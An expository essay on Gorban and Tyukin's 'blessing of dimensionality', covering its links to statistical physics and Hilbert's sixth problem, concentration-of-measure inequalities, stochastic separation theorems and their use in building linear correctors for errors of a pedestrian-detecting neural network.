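# Alexander Gorban and Ivan Tyukin on the "blessing of dimensionality" and the statistical physics of data

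## The 2018 paper and its central claim

The "blessing of dimensionality" refers to the ways high dimension makes data simpler to describe or separate. Dimension is the number of coordinates that describe each data point, so a patient with readings for 5,000 genes is a point in 5,000 dimensions. In *Blessing of dimensionality* (2018), Alexander Gorban and Ivan Tyukin argue that high-dimensional data can be easier to handle than data with a moderate number of coordinates, for the same geometric reason that a gas of very many molecules obeys simple laws.

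Gorban, an applied mathematician at the University of Leicester, came to the study of data from statistical physics, which derives the bulk behaviour of matter from the statistics of its particles. He worked for many years in Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, published a book on training neural networks in 1990, and received the Prigogine medal in 2003 for his work on thermodynamics away from equilibrium. He died on 21 September 2025. Tyukin was his colleague in Leicester's mathematics department and held a post in automation and control in Saint Petersburg.

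Their paper appeared in April 2018 in *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A*, in a theme issue on Hilbert's sixth problem, and the venue explains its unusual structure. In that problem, posed in 1900, the German mathematician David Hilbert called for physics to be given an axiomatic basis like that of geometry. Roughly the first third of the paper is intellectual history, running from geometry through probability and quantum mechanics to machine learning. The theorems follow, most of them from papers the two had recently written with various co-authors, and then an application in which small add-on classifiers catch particular errors of an AI system. Gorban (2018) introduced the issue in *Hilbert's Sixth Problem*. The issue's other papers cover quantum probability, the equations of fluids and, in one case, the management of oil and gas reservoirs.

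### Points, hyperplanes and samples

A table of data with N rows and n columns can be treated as N points in n-dimensional space, one for each row. A greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels becomes a single point with 10,000 coordinates. Sorting the points into classes means drawing boundaries between them, and the simplest boundary is a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it. In ordinary space it is a plane, in a plane it is a line, and on a line it is a point. In n dimensions, a hyperplane consists of the points whose weighted sum of coordinates, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, equals some fixed number t. Points with a larger sum lie on one side and points with a smaller sum lie on the other.

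Two sets are linearly separable if some hyperplane has all of one set on one side and all of the other set on the other. Gorban and Tyukin also call a single set linearly separable if a hyperplane can cut off each of its points from all the rest. Few sets in low dimensions have this property. On a line, only the two end points of a set can be cut off, so a set of three or more points is never separable. In a plane, the four corners of a square are separable, but adding the centre makes the set inseparable, because any line that has the centre on one side has at least one corner there too. If the centre is lifted out of the plane, the five points become the corners of a pyramid and the set is separable again. This is a simple example of the blessing of dimensionality, since the extra dimension makes the points easier to separate. In general, n + 1 points in n dimensions form the corners of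 a simplex, such as a triangle or tetrahedron, unless they all lie in one hyperplane, and a hyperplane can separate any group of the corners from the others. Mathematicians have long known this. Gorban and Tyukin's theorems are surprising because they show that a set can have far more than n + 1 points and still be separable.

Fisher's linear discriminant, which Ronald Fisher published in 1936, computes a dividing hyperplane directly from means and covariances, without repeated training steps. If the two classes have means m₁ and m₂ and covariance matrices C₁ and C₂, the weights are w = (C₁ + C₂)⁻¹(m₁ − m₂). The difference of means points from one class towards the other, and the inverse matrix gives less weight to directions in which the classes are widely spread, where that difference is less informative. The calculation is simpler still after whitening, which changes the coordinates so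 that the data are uncorrelated and have equal variance in every direction. Gorban, Makarov and Tyukin explain in *High-Dimensional Brain in a High-Dimensional World* (2020) that a point x is then separable from the others if (x, y) ≤ α(x, x) for every other point y, where (x, y) is the inner product and α is a threshold below 1. This means that, measured along the direction of x, no other point lies more than a fraction α of the way from the origin to x.

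Most of the theorems concern independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) samples, meaning that every point is drawn independently from the same fixed probability distribution. This assumption makes proofs possible and is standard in the theory of machine learning, but real data may not satisfy it. In *High-dimensional separability for one- and few-shot learning* (2021), Gorban, Grechuk and colleagues call the existence of one unchanging distribution in real life "a very strong hypothesis".

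### From the curse to the blessing

The phrase "curse of dimensionality" is older and better known than "blessing of dimensionality". The mathematician Richard Bellman coined it in the 1950s for the trouble he met when optimising functions of many variables. The standard list of what the curse covers comes from *High-Dimensional Data Analysis*, a lecture that the Stanford statistician David Donoho gave on 8 August 2000 (Donoho, 2000). He listed three difficulties: searching a high-dimensional space systematically, approximating a general function of many variables, and integrating one.

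Bellman illustrated the first difficulty with a search that tries every point of a grid laid over a cube with spacing 1/10. The grid has 10¹⁰ points in 10 dimensions and 10²⁰ in 20 dimensions. A computer that checks a billion points a second would finish the 10-dimensional search in ten seconds and the 20-dimensional one in more than 3,000 years. The other two difficulties grow in the same way. If all we know about a function is a limit on how steeply it can change (a Lipschitz condition), then approximating it everywhere in n dimensions to within an error ε, or integrating it to that accuracy, takes on the order of (1/ε)ⁿ evaluations.

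Collecting more data is a poor remedy. Donoho quotes a lower bound for estimating an unknown function of this kind from N noisy observations. The worst-case mean squared error of any method is at least a constant times N^(−2/(2+n)). With n = 10 the exponent is −1/6, so halving the squared error takes 64 times as much data. If the constant is 1, reducing the typical error to 0.1 takes 10¹² observations, in line with Donoho's remark that such a task needs trillions of samples.

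All of these results concern someone who knows almost nothing about the function and wants to know it everywhere. Bellman himself attributed the curse of dimensionality to "a demand for too much information", a phrase that Gorban and colleagues quote with approval. The blessing appears when the questions are more modest. *Limit Theorems as Blessing of Dimensionality* considers one such case, the joint effect of many random causes, which can be illustrated with dice. The exact distribution of the total of ten dice involves about 60 million combinations, and the curse is that each further die multiplies that number by six. But for the total of a thousand dice, the central limit theorem quickly gives a close approximation, a normal distribution with mean 3,500 and standard deviation 54. The approximation improves as more dice are added.

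Paul Kainen brought this way of thinking into data analysis in 1997. He drew partly on an old finding that heavily used communication networks have simple, highly accurate approximations. He gathered other cases in which having many parameters made computation easier, and suggested that the geometry of high-dimensional spaces explained them, provided the form of computing could take advantage of the dimensions.

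Donoho then gave the blessing as much weight as the curse and listed three forms of it. The first is concentration of measure, the tendency of well-behaved functions of many variables to take nearly the same value almost everywhere. The second is what he called dimension asymptotics. As the dimension n goes to infinity, a complicated quantity often approaches a known limiting law, as the largest of n independent normal variables does once suitably rescaled. The third, the approach to a continuum, is rather different. When the coordinates are samples of a smooth curve or a spectrum, taking more of them brings the data closer to a simple underlying object. The analysis gets easier because the data are simpler than their number of coordinates suggests.

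Gorban and Tyukin did not coin the term "blessing of dimensionality", and they do not claim to have. It is slightly unclear who did. *Fractional Norms and Quasinorms Do Not Help to Overcome the Curse* credits Kainen, while Gorban and colleagues cite both Kainen and a 1997 paper on the spatial median by Brown, Hall and Young. The phrase is natural enough for people to think of independently. In the 2006 post *High-dimensional data analysis*, a blogger on a Columbia University statistics blog was disappointed to find that Donoho had used it first.

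Donoho had already partly made the connection to physics. His abstract mentions the success of asymptotic methods in statistical physics as one sign of the blessing. Gorban and Tyukin quote the passage as though it were only about concentration of measure, a small slip, since Donoho regards the limiting laws as often a refinement of concentration. Their own mathematical contribution is the stochastic separation theorems, which give the probability that hyperplanes can separate each point of a random set from the rest, and the use of these theorems to correct AI errors. They also make the historical claim that the blessing of dimensionality continues a programme Hilbert began in 1900.

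### Hilbert's request and the line of "foundations"

Hilbert had already reworked geometry from explicit axioms in *The Foundations of Geometry*. In the sixth of his 23 problems, he asked mathematicians to do the same for the physical sciences in which mathematics already played an important part, beginning with probability and mechanics. Gorban picks out two more specific requests in Hilbert's explanation. The first was to accompany the axioms of probability with "a rigorous and satisfactory development of the method of mean values", above all in the kinetic theory of gases. Physicists computed the pressure of a gas as an average over its molecules and assumed that the average described the particular gas they were studying. Hilbert wanted to know when that assumption is justified. The second request was for a rigorous derivation of the laws of continuous matter from the motion of atoms.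 Gorban described this as still unfinished in 2018, and in 2025 Yu Deng, Zaher Hani and Xiao Ma derived equations of fluid motion from a system of colliding hard spheres via Boltzmann's kinetic equation. The argument about data rests on the first request, about averages.

Gorban and Tyukin then trace a succession of works with "foundations" in their titles. They follow Hilbert's geometry with John von Neumann's *Mathematical Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* (1932), Andrey Kolmogorov's *Foundations of the Theory of Probability* (1933), Aleksandr Khinchin's *Mathematical Foundations of Statistical Mechanics* (1943) and a 2002 paper by Felipe Cucker and Steve Smale on the mathematical foundations of learning. They use their own subtitle to present their paper as part of this series.

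The evidence for this lineage is strongest for von Neumann. He was Hilbert's assistant and helped turn the notes of Hilbert's seminar on the mathematics of quantum theory into a joint paper that set out what axiomatising a physical theory should achieve. His book never mentions the sixth problem, but his work with Hilbert makes the connection clear. Cucker and Smale wrote that they were trying to work in the spirit of Weyl's and von Neumann's contributions to quantum mechanics. This connects them to Hilbert's problem only through von Neumann, which is why Gorban and Tyukin call Cucker and Smale's paper a "grandchild" of the problem. That paper also has a mathematical connection, because it uses concentration inequalities to bound the probability that a function learned from a random sample reaches a given accuracy.

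The sixth problem's influence on Kolmogorov and Khinchin is harder to establish. Kolmogorov named *The Foundations of Geometry* as the model for his treatment of probability but did not cite the sixth problem, so he drew on Hilbert's method but may not have drawn on this particular problem. The evidence for Khinchin is weaker still. His subject matches Hilbert's request, and his title echoes von Neumann's. In their introduction, Gorban and Tyukin count Kolmogorov, "and, perhaps, Khinchin", among those whom the problem influenced directly. In their conclusion, they say more carefully that they have no doubt about the influence on probability and statistical mechanics but "no direct evidence" for it. That seems right, but the lack of direct evidence weakens the lineage as history, because the comparison with data depends most on Khinchin's statistical mechanics. It does not affect the mathematics,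 since a theorem about gases can hold for data whether or not Hilbert's problem influenced Khinchin.

### What "statistical physics of data" means

Khinchin based statistical mechanics on two kinds of theorem. Ergodic theorems give conditions under which a single system's average over time equals the average over all its possible states. Limit theorems describe what happens to a probability distribution as the number of variables grows. Physicists and mathematicians once hoped to find that smooth mechanical systems with many particles are typically ergodic, but they are not. According to Gorban and Tyukin, the dominant view now is that ergodicity is neither necessary nor sufficient for the foundations of statistical mechanics.

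The limit theorems survived, and they can be used outside physics. Khinchin wanted foundations that did not depend at all on the nature of the forces between particles. A theorem that does not involve forces or motion can apply just as well to a table of numbers.

The paper's central claim is that the main idea of statistical mechanics is itself a blessing of dimensionality. As the number of weakly interacting parts in a system tends to infinity (the thermodynamic limit), relatively simple, deterministic relations among a few large-scale variables come to describe the whole. Gorban and Tyukin summarize this as "More means less". A litre of air holds more than 10²² molecules, and describing its state fully would take three position coordinates and three velocity coordinates for each, but an engineer can work with just pressure, volume and temperature. The simplest mathematical reason is that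 the average of n independent quantities fluctuates 1/√n times as much as any one of them. That is a tenth as much for a hundred quantities and about a hundred-billionth as much for 10²².

In the analogy with a gas, the molecules correspond to the coordinates of a data point, and the whole data point corresponds to one complete state of the gas. A dataset is something like what the American physicist Josiah Willard Gibbs called an ensemble, a collection of possible states of one system. The blessing of dimensionality comes from adding coordinates rather than data points, provided that the new coordinates carry information of their own, as weakly interacting molecules do and neighbouring pixels in a photograph often do not.

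Gorban and Tyukin therefore use "statistical physics of data" in a narrow sense, to refer to limit theorems for many variables. Machine learning researchers have also borrowed simulated annealing, a search method that imitates the slow cooling of a metal, and have applied the theory of spin glasses, which are magnets with disordered interactions, to the behaviour of neural networks. Gorban and Tyukin mention both but expressly leave them aside. They need the limit theorems in a stricter form than a physicist usually does. With 10²² molecules, it rarely matters how quickly the limit sets in. A dataset may have a few hundred or a few thousand useful coordinates, so a statement about infinite n is of little help without an inequality that bounds the error at a particular n.

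## How concentration of measure both helps and hinders

The simplest inequality of this kind concerns the volume of a ball. Multiplying the radius of an n-dimensional ball by r multiplies its volume by rⁿ, because each dimension scales by r. The inner ball with 90% of the radius therefore has 73% of the volume in three dimensions, but only about 0.003% in a hundred. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, compare the effect to peeling an orange, where in high dimensions even a very thin peel takes nearly all of the fruit with it. A shell whose thickness is t/n of the radius leaves about e^(−t) of the volume inside, so in 1,000 dimensions the outermost 0.5% of the radius contains more than 99% of the volume. Gorban and Tyukin note that the argument works for the ball of any norm, including a cube.

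### Two descriptions of a gas

Gibbs used this geometry to argue in 1902 that two ways of describing a gas give the same averages when there are very many molecules. A gas in a perfectly insulated box has a fixed energy, and its natural distribution is uniform over all states with that energy (the microcanonical ensemble). A gas that exchanges heat with surroundings at temperature T has a fluctuating energy, and a state with energy E has a probability proportional to e^(−E/kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant (the canonical ensemble). The canonical ensemble is far easier to use because the probabilities of independent parts multiply.

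If the forces between molecules are negligible, the energy is proportional to the sum of the squared velocity components. The states of fixed energy then form a sphere, and the fixed-temperature distribution is a Gaussian cloud in the same space. The cloud is densest at its centre, but the centre has so little volume that nearly all of the cloud lies in a thin shell. With n velocity components, the relative fluctuation in energy is √(2/n), which for 10²² molecules is less than one part in a hundred billion. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of small neural ensembles in high-dimensional brain*, Gorban, Makarov and Tyukin (2018) give the purely geometric version, that in high dimensions a uniform distribution in a ball, a uniform distribution on its surface and a Gaussian with the same mean squared radius are equivalent.

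For real gases, the result holds only under certain conditions on the forces, and it can fail for long-range forces such as gravity. Baldovin, Gradenigo and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the foundations of statistical mechanics* that Boltzmann had shown before Gibbs that the two ensembles are equivalent for large systems.

### Near every equator

In high dimensions, most of a sphere's area lies near its equator. If x is a random point on the unit sphere in n dimensions, then x₁² + … + xₙ² = 1. By symmetry, each coordinate has mean 0 and its square averages 1/n, so its standard deviation is 1/√n. The band within 0.1 of the equatorial plane contains 10% of the area in three dimensions and about 99.8% in 1,000 dimensions.

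Any direction can serve as north, so nearly all points on a high-dimensional sphere lie close to any one equator. No point lies close to all of them, since every point is the pole of some equator.

Maxwell's distribution of molecular velocities is an example of such a projection. In a gas with fixed kinetic energy E and molecules of mass m, the n velocity components are the coordinates of a point on a sphere of radius √(2E/m). Each component is the projection of that point onto a line. For large n it follows a bell curve whose standard deviation is the radius divided by √n. At a given temperature, E is proportional to n, so the radius grows like √n and the standard deviation stays at √(kT/m), or about 295 metres per second for nitrogen at room temperature.

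### Lévy's lemma

The French mathematician Paul Lévy noticed that projections are only one example of a much wider class of functions that behave this way. A function f is η-Lipschitz if |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ η‖x − y‖ for all x and y, so that moving a distance s changes its value by at most ηs. If x is uniformly distributed on the unit sphere and M is the median of f, then

P(|f(x) − M| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−nε²/(2η²)).

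With n = 10,000 and η = 1, fewer than 8 points in a million have a value more than 0.05 from the median. Concentration can fail without the Lipschitz condition. For example, a function equal to 1 on the northern hemisphere and −1 on the southern one jumps at the equator, near which nearly all the points lie, and its values do not concentrate in any dimension.

Gorban and Tyukin also give a version of the lemma for the mean instead of the median, in which the exponent is divided by a constant of up to 9π³, about 279. If the constant is that large, the bound in the example above exceeds 1 and gives no information. The weakness comes from the constant, since the median version alone implies that the mean and median of a 1-Lipschitz function differ by at most about 2.5/√n, or 0.025 here. For a gas, Gorban and Tyukin interpret the lemma as an upper limit on the fluctuations of any sufficiently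 regular observable quantity.

### Why ergodicity drops out, and what data lack

These results give the share of all possible states in which a quantity is close to its typical value, and do not describe how a system moves between states. If that share is overwhelming, the time average for a gas will also be close to the typical value, as long as the gas does not spend long periods in the few exceptional states. The gas does not have to visit every state, so the limit theorems do not require ergodicity.

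Khinchin proved a theorem of this kind for quantities that are sums over single molecules, such as kinetic energy. For N molecules, the probability that the time average differs from the average over all states by a relative amount of c₁N^(−1/4) or more is at most c₂N^(−1/4), where both constants are of order one. For 10²² molecules, N^(−1/4) is about three in a million. In *Khinchin's ergodicity and typicality in statistical mechanics*, Lucente, Baldovin and colleagues (2026) support Khinchin's view with a chain of particles joined by ideal springs. The chain has as many conserved quantities as particles, so it is very far from ergodic. Yet the distribution of a single particle's velocity over time approaches Maxwell's distribution as the chain gets longer.

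That does not settle the matter for physics. *A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics* (2008) objects that Khinchin has to ignore a set of states that is small but not of measure zero, and that this needs justification. Khinchin himself called it a methodological paradox that his proof treats the molecules as if they did not interact, although a gas reaches equilibrium only through interactions. Peter Mazur and Jan van der Linden later extended the theorem to short-range forces. But starting conditions can still matter. In a computer experiment of the 1950s, Enrico Fermi and his collaborators put all the energy of a chain with slightly non-linear springs into one mode of vibration, and it did not spread evenly over the others, even after a long time. Lucente and colleagues write that the reasons for the success of Gibbs's ensembles are "still debated".

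Part of this difficulty disappears with data, because data points do not move and there is no time average to explain. But in a gas, motion under the laws of mechanics preserves volume in the space of states, so a uniform distribution over the states of equal energy is a natural choice. There is no comparable reason to choose a particular distribution for photographs or medical records. Data can also lie along a line or a gently curving surface within a space of many coordinates, and Gorban and colleagues do not count such data as high-dimensional. The analogy with a gas therefore supplies the inequalities, but anyone who applies them to data still has to show that the distribution is suitable.

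### Nearly equal distances

The distance from x to a fixed point q is a 1-Lipschitz function of x, by the triangle inequality. Lévy's lemma then implies that nearly all points of a high-dimensional sphere are at nearly the same distance from q. Points whose coordinates are independent standard normal variables behave similarly. In their 2020 review, Gorban and colleagues describe such points as having nearly equal lengths and nearly perpendicular directions, with distances between them about √2 times their lengths. For n = 10,000, the lengths are close to 100, and the distances are close to 141 with a standard deviation of about 1. In two dimensions, the standard deviation of the distance is about half its mean.

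Concentration of measure simplifies the shape of a data set. The points in a random sample are all about equally far apart, roughly like the corners of a regular simplex, and a few numbers describe the sample well. But concentration also undermines any method that depends on finding the most similar case. Among 1,000 random points in 10,000 dimensions, the nearest to a new random point is typically about 139 away and the farthest about 144. Being the nearest then means little, and a small measurement error can change which point is nearest. Both effects come from distances being nearly equal, which is why Gorban and Tyukin call the blessing and the curse two sides of one coin.

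Kůrková (2019), in *Some insights from high-dimensional spheres*, traces both the benefit and the difficulty to a single bound. The polar cap around a unit vector g consists of the unit vectors whose inner product with g is at least ε, and it covers at most e^(−nε²/2) of the sphere's area, where n is the dimension. With ε = 0.1, this bound is 0.7% for n = 1,000 and about 2 × 10⁻²² for n = 10,000. Such small caps help by making the inner product of g with a random vector predictably close to zero. They also hinder, because a sphere has room for an enormous number of them and therefore contains more distinct directions than any search could cover.

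### Counting nearly orthogonal vectors

At most n vectors in n dimensions can be exactly perpendicular to one another. Two unit vectors are ε-orthogonal if their inner product is smaller than ε in absolute value, and ε = 0.1 allows angles between about 84 and 96 degrees. Paul Kainen and Věra Kůrková showed in 1993 that with this small tolerance, the possible number of vectors grows exponentially with n. This is because each vector rules out only two caps of the sphere, one around itself and one on the opposite side. For large n, the two caps together take up no more than about e^(−nε²/2) of the sphere, so vectors can be added until there are at least about e^(nε²/2) of them.

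Gorban, Tyukin and colleagues (2015), in *Approximation with Random Bases*, showed that no careful choice is necessary. If k random vectors are already in place, the next one is ε-orthogonal to all of them with probability at least 1 − k·e^(−nε²/2). Multiplying these probabilities for N vectors gives at least (1 − N·e^(−nε²/2))^N, which is approximately exp(−N²e^(−nε²/2)). This stays above 1 − θ as long as

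N < e^(ε²n/4) · [ln(1/(1 − θ))]^(1/2).

The exponent is half of what a careful choice achieves, because the number of pairs that could fail grows like N². Shared birthdays are common in small groups for the same reason.

For ε = 0.1 and θ = 0.01, the bound allows about 7 billion vectors in 10,000 dimensions. In 1,000 dimensions it allows only 1.2, so it does not guarantee even one pair. Most of this limitation is real rather than a defect of the proof. About 0.16% of random pairs in 1,000 dimensions fall outside the tolerance of 0.1, so a set of 40 vectors, which has 780 pairs, usually includes at least one such pair. The guaranteed number exceeds n only once n reaches about 4,300. The bound depends on ε and n through the product ε²n, so doubling the tolerance to 0.2 raises the guarantee in 1,000 dimensions to about 2,200 vectors.

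Gorban and colleagues tested the formula by drawing random vectors from a cube until one was not nearly orthogonal to all the earlier ones, with a tolerance of about 0.058. The number of vectors they collected grew with dimension much as the formula predicts. They also examined image features with 1,920 coordinates, from pictures of faces and other things, and found that the angles between them clustered around 90 degrees. This test is more limited, because for each class they compared one randomly chosen vector with the rest, and it does not check the exponential count.

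The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, from 1984, puts the same geometry to practical use. It shows that m points in a space of very many dimensions can be mapped into far fewer while nearly preserving all the distances between them. One way is to project the points onto random directions and rescale the result. The projected length of the difference between any two points concentrates around its typical value, and a large error is so unlikely that all m(m − 1)/2 distances can be nearly preserved at once. By a standard bound, about 12,000 dimensions are enough to keep every squared distance among a million points within 10% of its original value, however many dimensions the points started in.

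### The dilemma of random bases

Random directions are much less useful for building up a particular vector. Some neural networks use them for this. Their designers set the inner units at random and train only the coefficients that combine the outputs, which replaces a hard optimisation problem with a linear one. Published results give an error of order 1/√N for N random units, whatever the dimension d of the input. But Andrew Barron had proved that if only the linear coefficients are adjustable, the worst-case error cannot shrink faster than about N^(−1/d). Gorban and colleagues reconciled the two results by noting that the faster rate holds only with some probability and includes a constant that may be very large.

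They explained that approximation is difficult because a target vector y is almost perpendicular to nearly every random vector, so each one contributes very little towards it. They concluded that it takes either exponentially many random vectors with bounded coefficients or slightly fewer than n vectors with coefficients of any size. The second option is ill-conditioned, meaning that small errors in the data cause large errors in the result. In 10,000 dimensions, for example, combinations of 9,900 random vectors come within about 0.1 of a typical unit vector, but they can magnify errors up to 200 times.

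This dichotomy, which Gorban and Tyukin call "fundamental", depends on what "bounded" means. Suppose the absolute values of the coefficients add up to at most C. To reach y, at least one of the random vectors must then have an inner product with y of at least 1/C in absolute value. The cap bound makes such vectors exponentially rare, so the number required grows like e^(n/(2C²)). This fits the approximation theory they started from, in which the coefficients are positive and add up to 1. If the limit applies only to the sum of the squared coefficients, the dichotomy disappears. Standard results on random matrices show that 2n random unit vectors are very likely to represent every unit vector exactly, with squared coefficients that add up to less than 6.

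The 2015 paper's experiments show that random units can be inefficient even on easy problems. In one, the target was a constant function on the interval from 0 to 1, which a single rectangular pulse of the right width and position reproduces perfectly. Gorban and colleagues added up to 500 pulses of random width and position, computing the best coefficients at each step. In 20 runs, the error fell quickly over the first 100 pulses or so and then almost stopped falling, because the remaining error consisted of ever narrower spikes that a new random pulse was unlikely to match. In another experiment, on a curve with three bumps, a fully trained network of six units did better than 100 random units. Both targets are functions of one variable, and Gorban and colleagues offer concentration of measure only as a possible explanation for the stalled error. As a remedy, they suggest using prior knowledge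 about the target, for example by splitting the problem into lower-dimensional parts, so that the random choices no longer have to cover every direction equally.

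## Why single points can be separated from a large random set

In high dimensions, random vectors are nearly perpendicular to a target vector, which makes the target hard to approximate by combining them but easy to separate from them. Nearly every other point in a random set has only a small component along the target's direction, so a hyperplane placed far enough out in that direction separates the target from the others. The stochastic separation theorems quantify how likely this separation is.

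### The theorem for a ball

Suppose M points fall independently and uniformly in an n-dimensional ball of radius 1. Pick one of them, x, and a number r between 0 and 1. Place a hyperplane at distance r from the centre, perpendicular to the direction of x. Gorban and Tyukin show that x lies beyond the hyperplane, and all the other points on the near side, with probability at least

1 − rⁿ − 0.5(M − 1)ρⁿ, where ρ = √(1 − r²).

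If every point gets its own hyperplane at this distance, all M hyperplanes succeed together with probability at least

1 − M·rⁿ − 0.5M(M − 1)ρⁿ.

The proof adds the probabilities of two kinds of failure. The hyperplane fails to separate x if x lies in the inner ball of radius r, which has a fraction rⁿ of the unit ball's volume. It also fails if another point lands in the cap it cuts off. The hyperplane meets the unit ball in a disc of radius ρ, and every point of the cap is within ρ of the disc's centre. The cap therefore fits inside half of a ball of radius ρ, which has a fraction 0.5ρⁿ of the unit ball's volume. Adding rⁿ for x and 0.5ρⁿ for each of the other M − 1 points gives the first bound. Summing these failure probabilities over all M choices of x gives the second.

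The value of r can be chosen freely. A larger r shrinks the cap but makes it more likely that x falls short of the hyperplane. With n = 100, M = 1,000,000 and r = 0.75, rⁿ is about 3.2 × 10⁻¹³ and 0.5ρⁿ is about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁹. For the whole set, the two terms are 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ and 5.6 × 10⁻⁷, so the chance that any of the million points fails is below one in a million. The old result about simplexes covers only 101 points in this dimension. If a 99% probability of success is enough, the set can have more than 700 million points, and that limit grows about elevenfold with every ten additional dimensions.

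The theorem guarantees little in low dimensions. With n = 10 and M = 1,000, the term M·rⁿ is below 1 only if r is at most about 0.5, and the other term is then above 100,000. No value of r gives a guarantee for the whole set, though with the best r, one chosen point still has at least a 54% chance of being separable from the rest. Both formulas are only lower bounds, so the true probabilities may be much higher.

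David Donoho and Jared Tanner had already shown in 2009 that a point of a high-dimensional Gaussian sample is very likely to be linearly separable from the rest, as Gorban, Golubkov and colleagues (2018) recount in *Correction of AI systems by linear discriminants*. The new finding was that Fisher's discriminant is good enough to separate it. The usual alternative, a support vector machine, searches for the dividing hyperplane with the widest margin, and in the worst case the computation it needs grows with the cube of the number of points. The ball theorem requires no search, because the point itself determines the direction.

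### Independent coordinates, and how cautious the bounds are

In *Stochastic Separation Theorems*, Gorban and Tyukin (2017) proved a similar result for points in a cube. The coordinates must be independent, lie between 0 and 1 and have variances above some minimum, but they can follow different distributions. Once centred, the points again have nearly equal lengths and nearly perpendicular directions, so each reaches farther along its own direction than the others do. As n grows, the probability of failure again falls exponentially and the permitted number of points rises exponentially.

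The constants are much worse than for the ball. For 10,000 points spread evenly through the cube, the theorem guarantees a 99% chance of separating one chosen point only when the dimension reaches about 4,300. In *Fast Construction of Correcting Ensembles for Legacy Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Tyukin, Gorban and colleagues (2018) lower this to about 450 and call even that estimate "rather conservative". Simulations by Gorban, Burton and colleagues (2016), in *One-Trial Correction of Legacy AI Systems and Stochastic Separation Theorems*, show that it is. They generated samples of the same size and counted the points that could be cut off by a hyperplane perpendicular to the point's own direction. In the cube, 94.7% of points could be cut off this way in 20 dimensions and 99.9% in 30. For Gaussian points, the figures were 77% and 98%.

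Even at 99.9%, about eight of the 10,000 points fail this test. The set therefore almost certainly contains some failures, although a single chosen point is very unlikely to fail.

### Several points behind one hyperplane

AI systems usually make more than one mistake, so it would be useful to separate several errors at once. For a group of m points, Gorban and Tyukin use a hyperplane perpendicular to the group's average vector. How well this works depends on how similar the points' directions are.

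If m points near the surface are perpendicular to one another, their average has a length of only 1/√m, and each point extends only that far in the direction of the average. The hyperplane must therefore be that close to the centre, which enlarges the cap beyond it. For ten such points in 100 dimensions, the hyperplane is 0.32 from the centre, and the bound on the expected number of other points beyond it is about 2,600 in a million. If every pair in the group instead has an inner product of 0.5, the hyperplane can stay at least 0.71 from the centre however large the group is, and the expected number of other points beyond it, out of a million, is less than one billionth.

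Random points in a high-dimensional ball are nearly perpendicular to one another, so they almost never form a group of similar points. The theorem is useful for groups of errors only if real errors resemble one another.

### Correctors

Gorban and Tyukin apply this result to AI systems already in service, which they call legacy systems. Retraining such a system to remove an error takes time and computing power, and may introduce new errors. They propose leaving the system unchanged and adding a corrector, which consists of a classifier for situations in which the system is likely to be wrong and a rule for what to do then, such as reversing the decision. They require that a corrector be simple, leave the system's existing skills unchanged, learn quickly without repeated training steps, and allow new corrections that do not undo the old ones.

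To build a corrector, an engineer records the inputs, internal signals and outputs behind each decision as one long vector, and an outside judge labels the decision correct or incorrect. The algorithm subtracts the mean from all the vectors. If the data hardly vary in some directions, it keeps only the leading principal components, the directions in which they vary most, because Fisher's formula inverts a covariance matrix and would otherwise be unreliable. It then whitens the data and, following the theorem for groups, sorts the errors into clusters whose members are positively correlated. For each cluster, it computes Fisher's discriminant and sets the threshold so that every known error in the cluster lies beyond the hyperplane. The corrector then flags any decision whose vector falls beyond one of the hyperplanes as a suspected error.

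The engineer can treat the system and its corrector as a new system and add another corrector, forming a cascade. A second hyperplane can also help when the first flags some correct decisions along with an error. Gorban and colleagues point out that in n dimensions it can separate up to n − 1 of those correct decisions from the error, because so few points in general position can always be separated from it.

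### The pedestrian test

In a 2016 paper, Gorban and colleagues tried the method on a pedestrian detector. They trained VGG-11, a neural network for images, on 114,000 pictures of pedestrians and 375,000 other pictures, until it classified all of them correctly. They wanted to remove false positives, which are detections where there was no pedestrian. For each detection, they took 4,096 signals from one of the network's last layers.

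They began with a hyperplane perpendicular to the error's direction, without whitening. It removed the chosen false positive, but on average also 2.1% of the 114,000 true detections, or about 2,400. If the raw signals had been uniformly distributed in a 4,096-dimensional ball, it would have removed practically none, so their distribution was far from uniform. Fisher's discriminant, however, removed single false positives without losing one true detection in any of 25 trials, even after a reduction to 50 principal components.

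One Fisher hyperplane could also remove 25 randomly chosen false positives together, again without losing any true detections, if it used more than 87 components. This was better than the theorem predicts. If the errors had been uncorrelated points in a uniform ball of that dimension, roughly 3,000 of the true detections would have landed on the wrong side. Presumably the false positives had something in common that set them apart from pedestrians.

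Gorban and Tyukin used a harder test in their 2018 paper. In a video of streets in Nottingham, the network made 2,896 true detections and 189 false ones, and they used a single hyperplane in 2,000 dimensions to remove false positives. The hyperplane removed one false positive without removing any true detections, but as they built it on more false positives, it removed a growing number of true detections too. Gorban and Tyukin explain this decline by the theorem for groups. They had picked the errors at random and had not clustered them. The average of unrelated errors lies close to the centre, so the hyperplane moves closer to the centre and removes more detections of both kinds.

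A support vector machine, not Fisher's discriminant, produced the most striking result on this video, removing 13 false positives without losing a true detection. But it trains iteratively, so it gives up the quick learning that a corrector is supposed to have. On a second video, it removed all 31 false positives and lost one of 490 true detections. On a third, it removed all 9 false positives but lost 118 of 4,288 true detections, which looks like a bad trade if the purpose is to avoid hitting people.

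For each of the three videos, the researchers built the corrector on false positives from the same video they tested it on. The Fisher hyperplane removed many more false positives than they had used to build it, which is some evidence that it generalises. But successive frames of a street show much the same scene, so some of the extra false positives it removed may be the same object, such as a lamp post, in a later frame.

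### Teachers, students and single neurons

Another AI system can label the errors. Gorban and Tyukin call this knowledge transfer: a "teacher" system processes the same inputs as a "student", and every disagreement counts as an error by the student. Correctors built from these cases bring the student's answers closer to the teacher's without retraining. The student will also pick up the teacher's mistakes, since the procedure does not check which system was right. Gorban and colleagues report that the process can run automatically between pedestrian detectors, removing the student's errors in batches.

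The same mathematics may help explain why some neurons in the human brain, called "grandmother cells" or concept cells, respond to one particular person or object and to hardly anything else. In the simplest model, a neuron adds up its weighted inputs and fires if the total passes a threshold, so a hyperplane separates the inputs that make it fire from those that don't. By the separation theorems, a single neuron with enough inputs can be extremely selective. Gorban and colleagues also use a model of this kind to explain how a neuron could learn a new item by associating it with a known one. Experiments still need to test whether the inputs to real neurons have suitable statistics.

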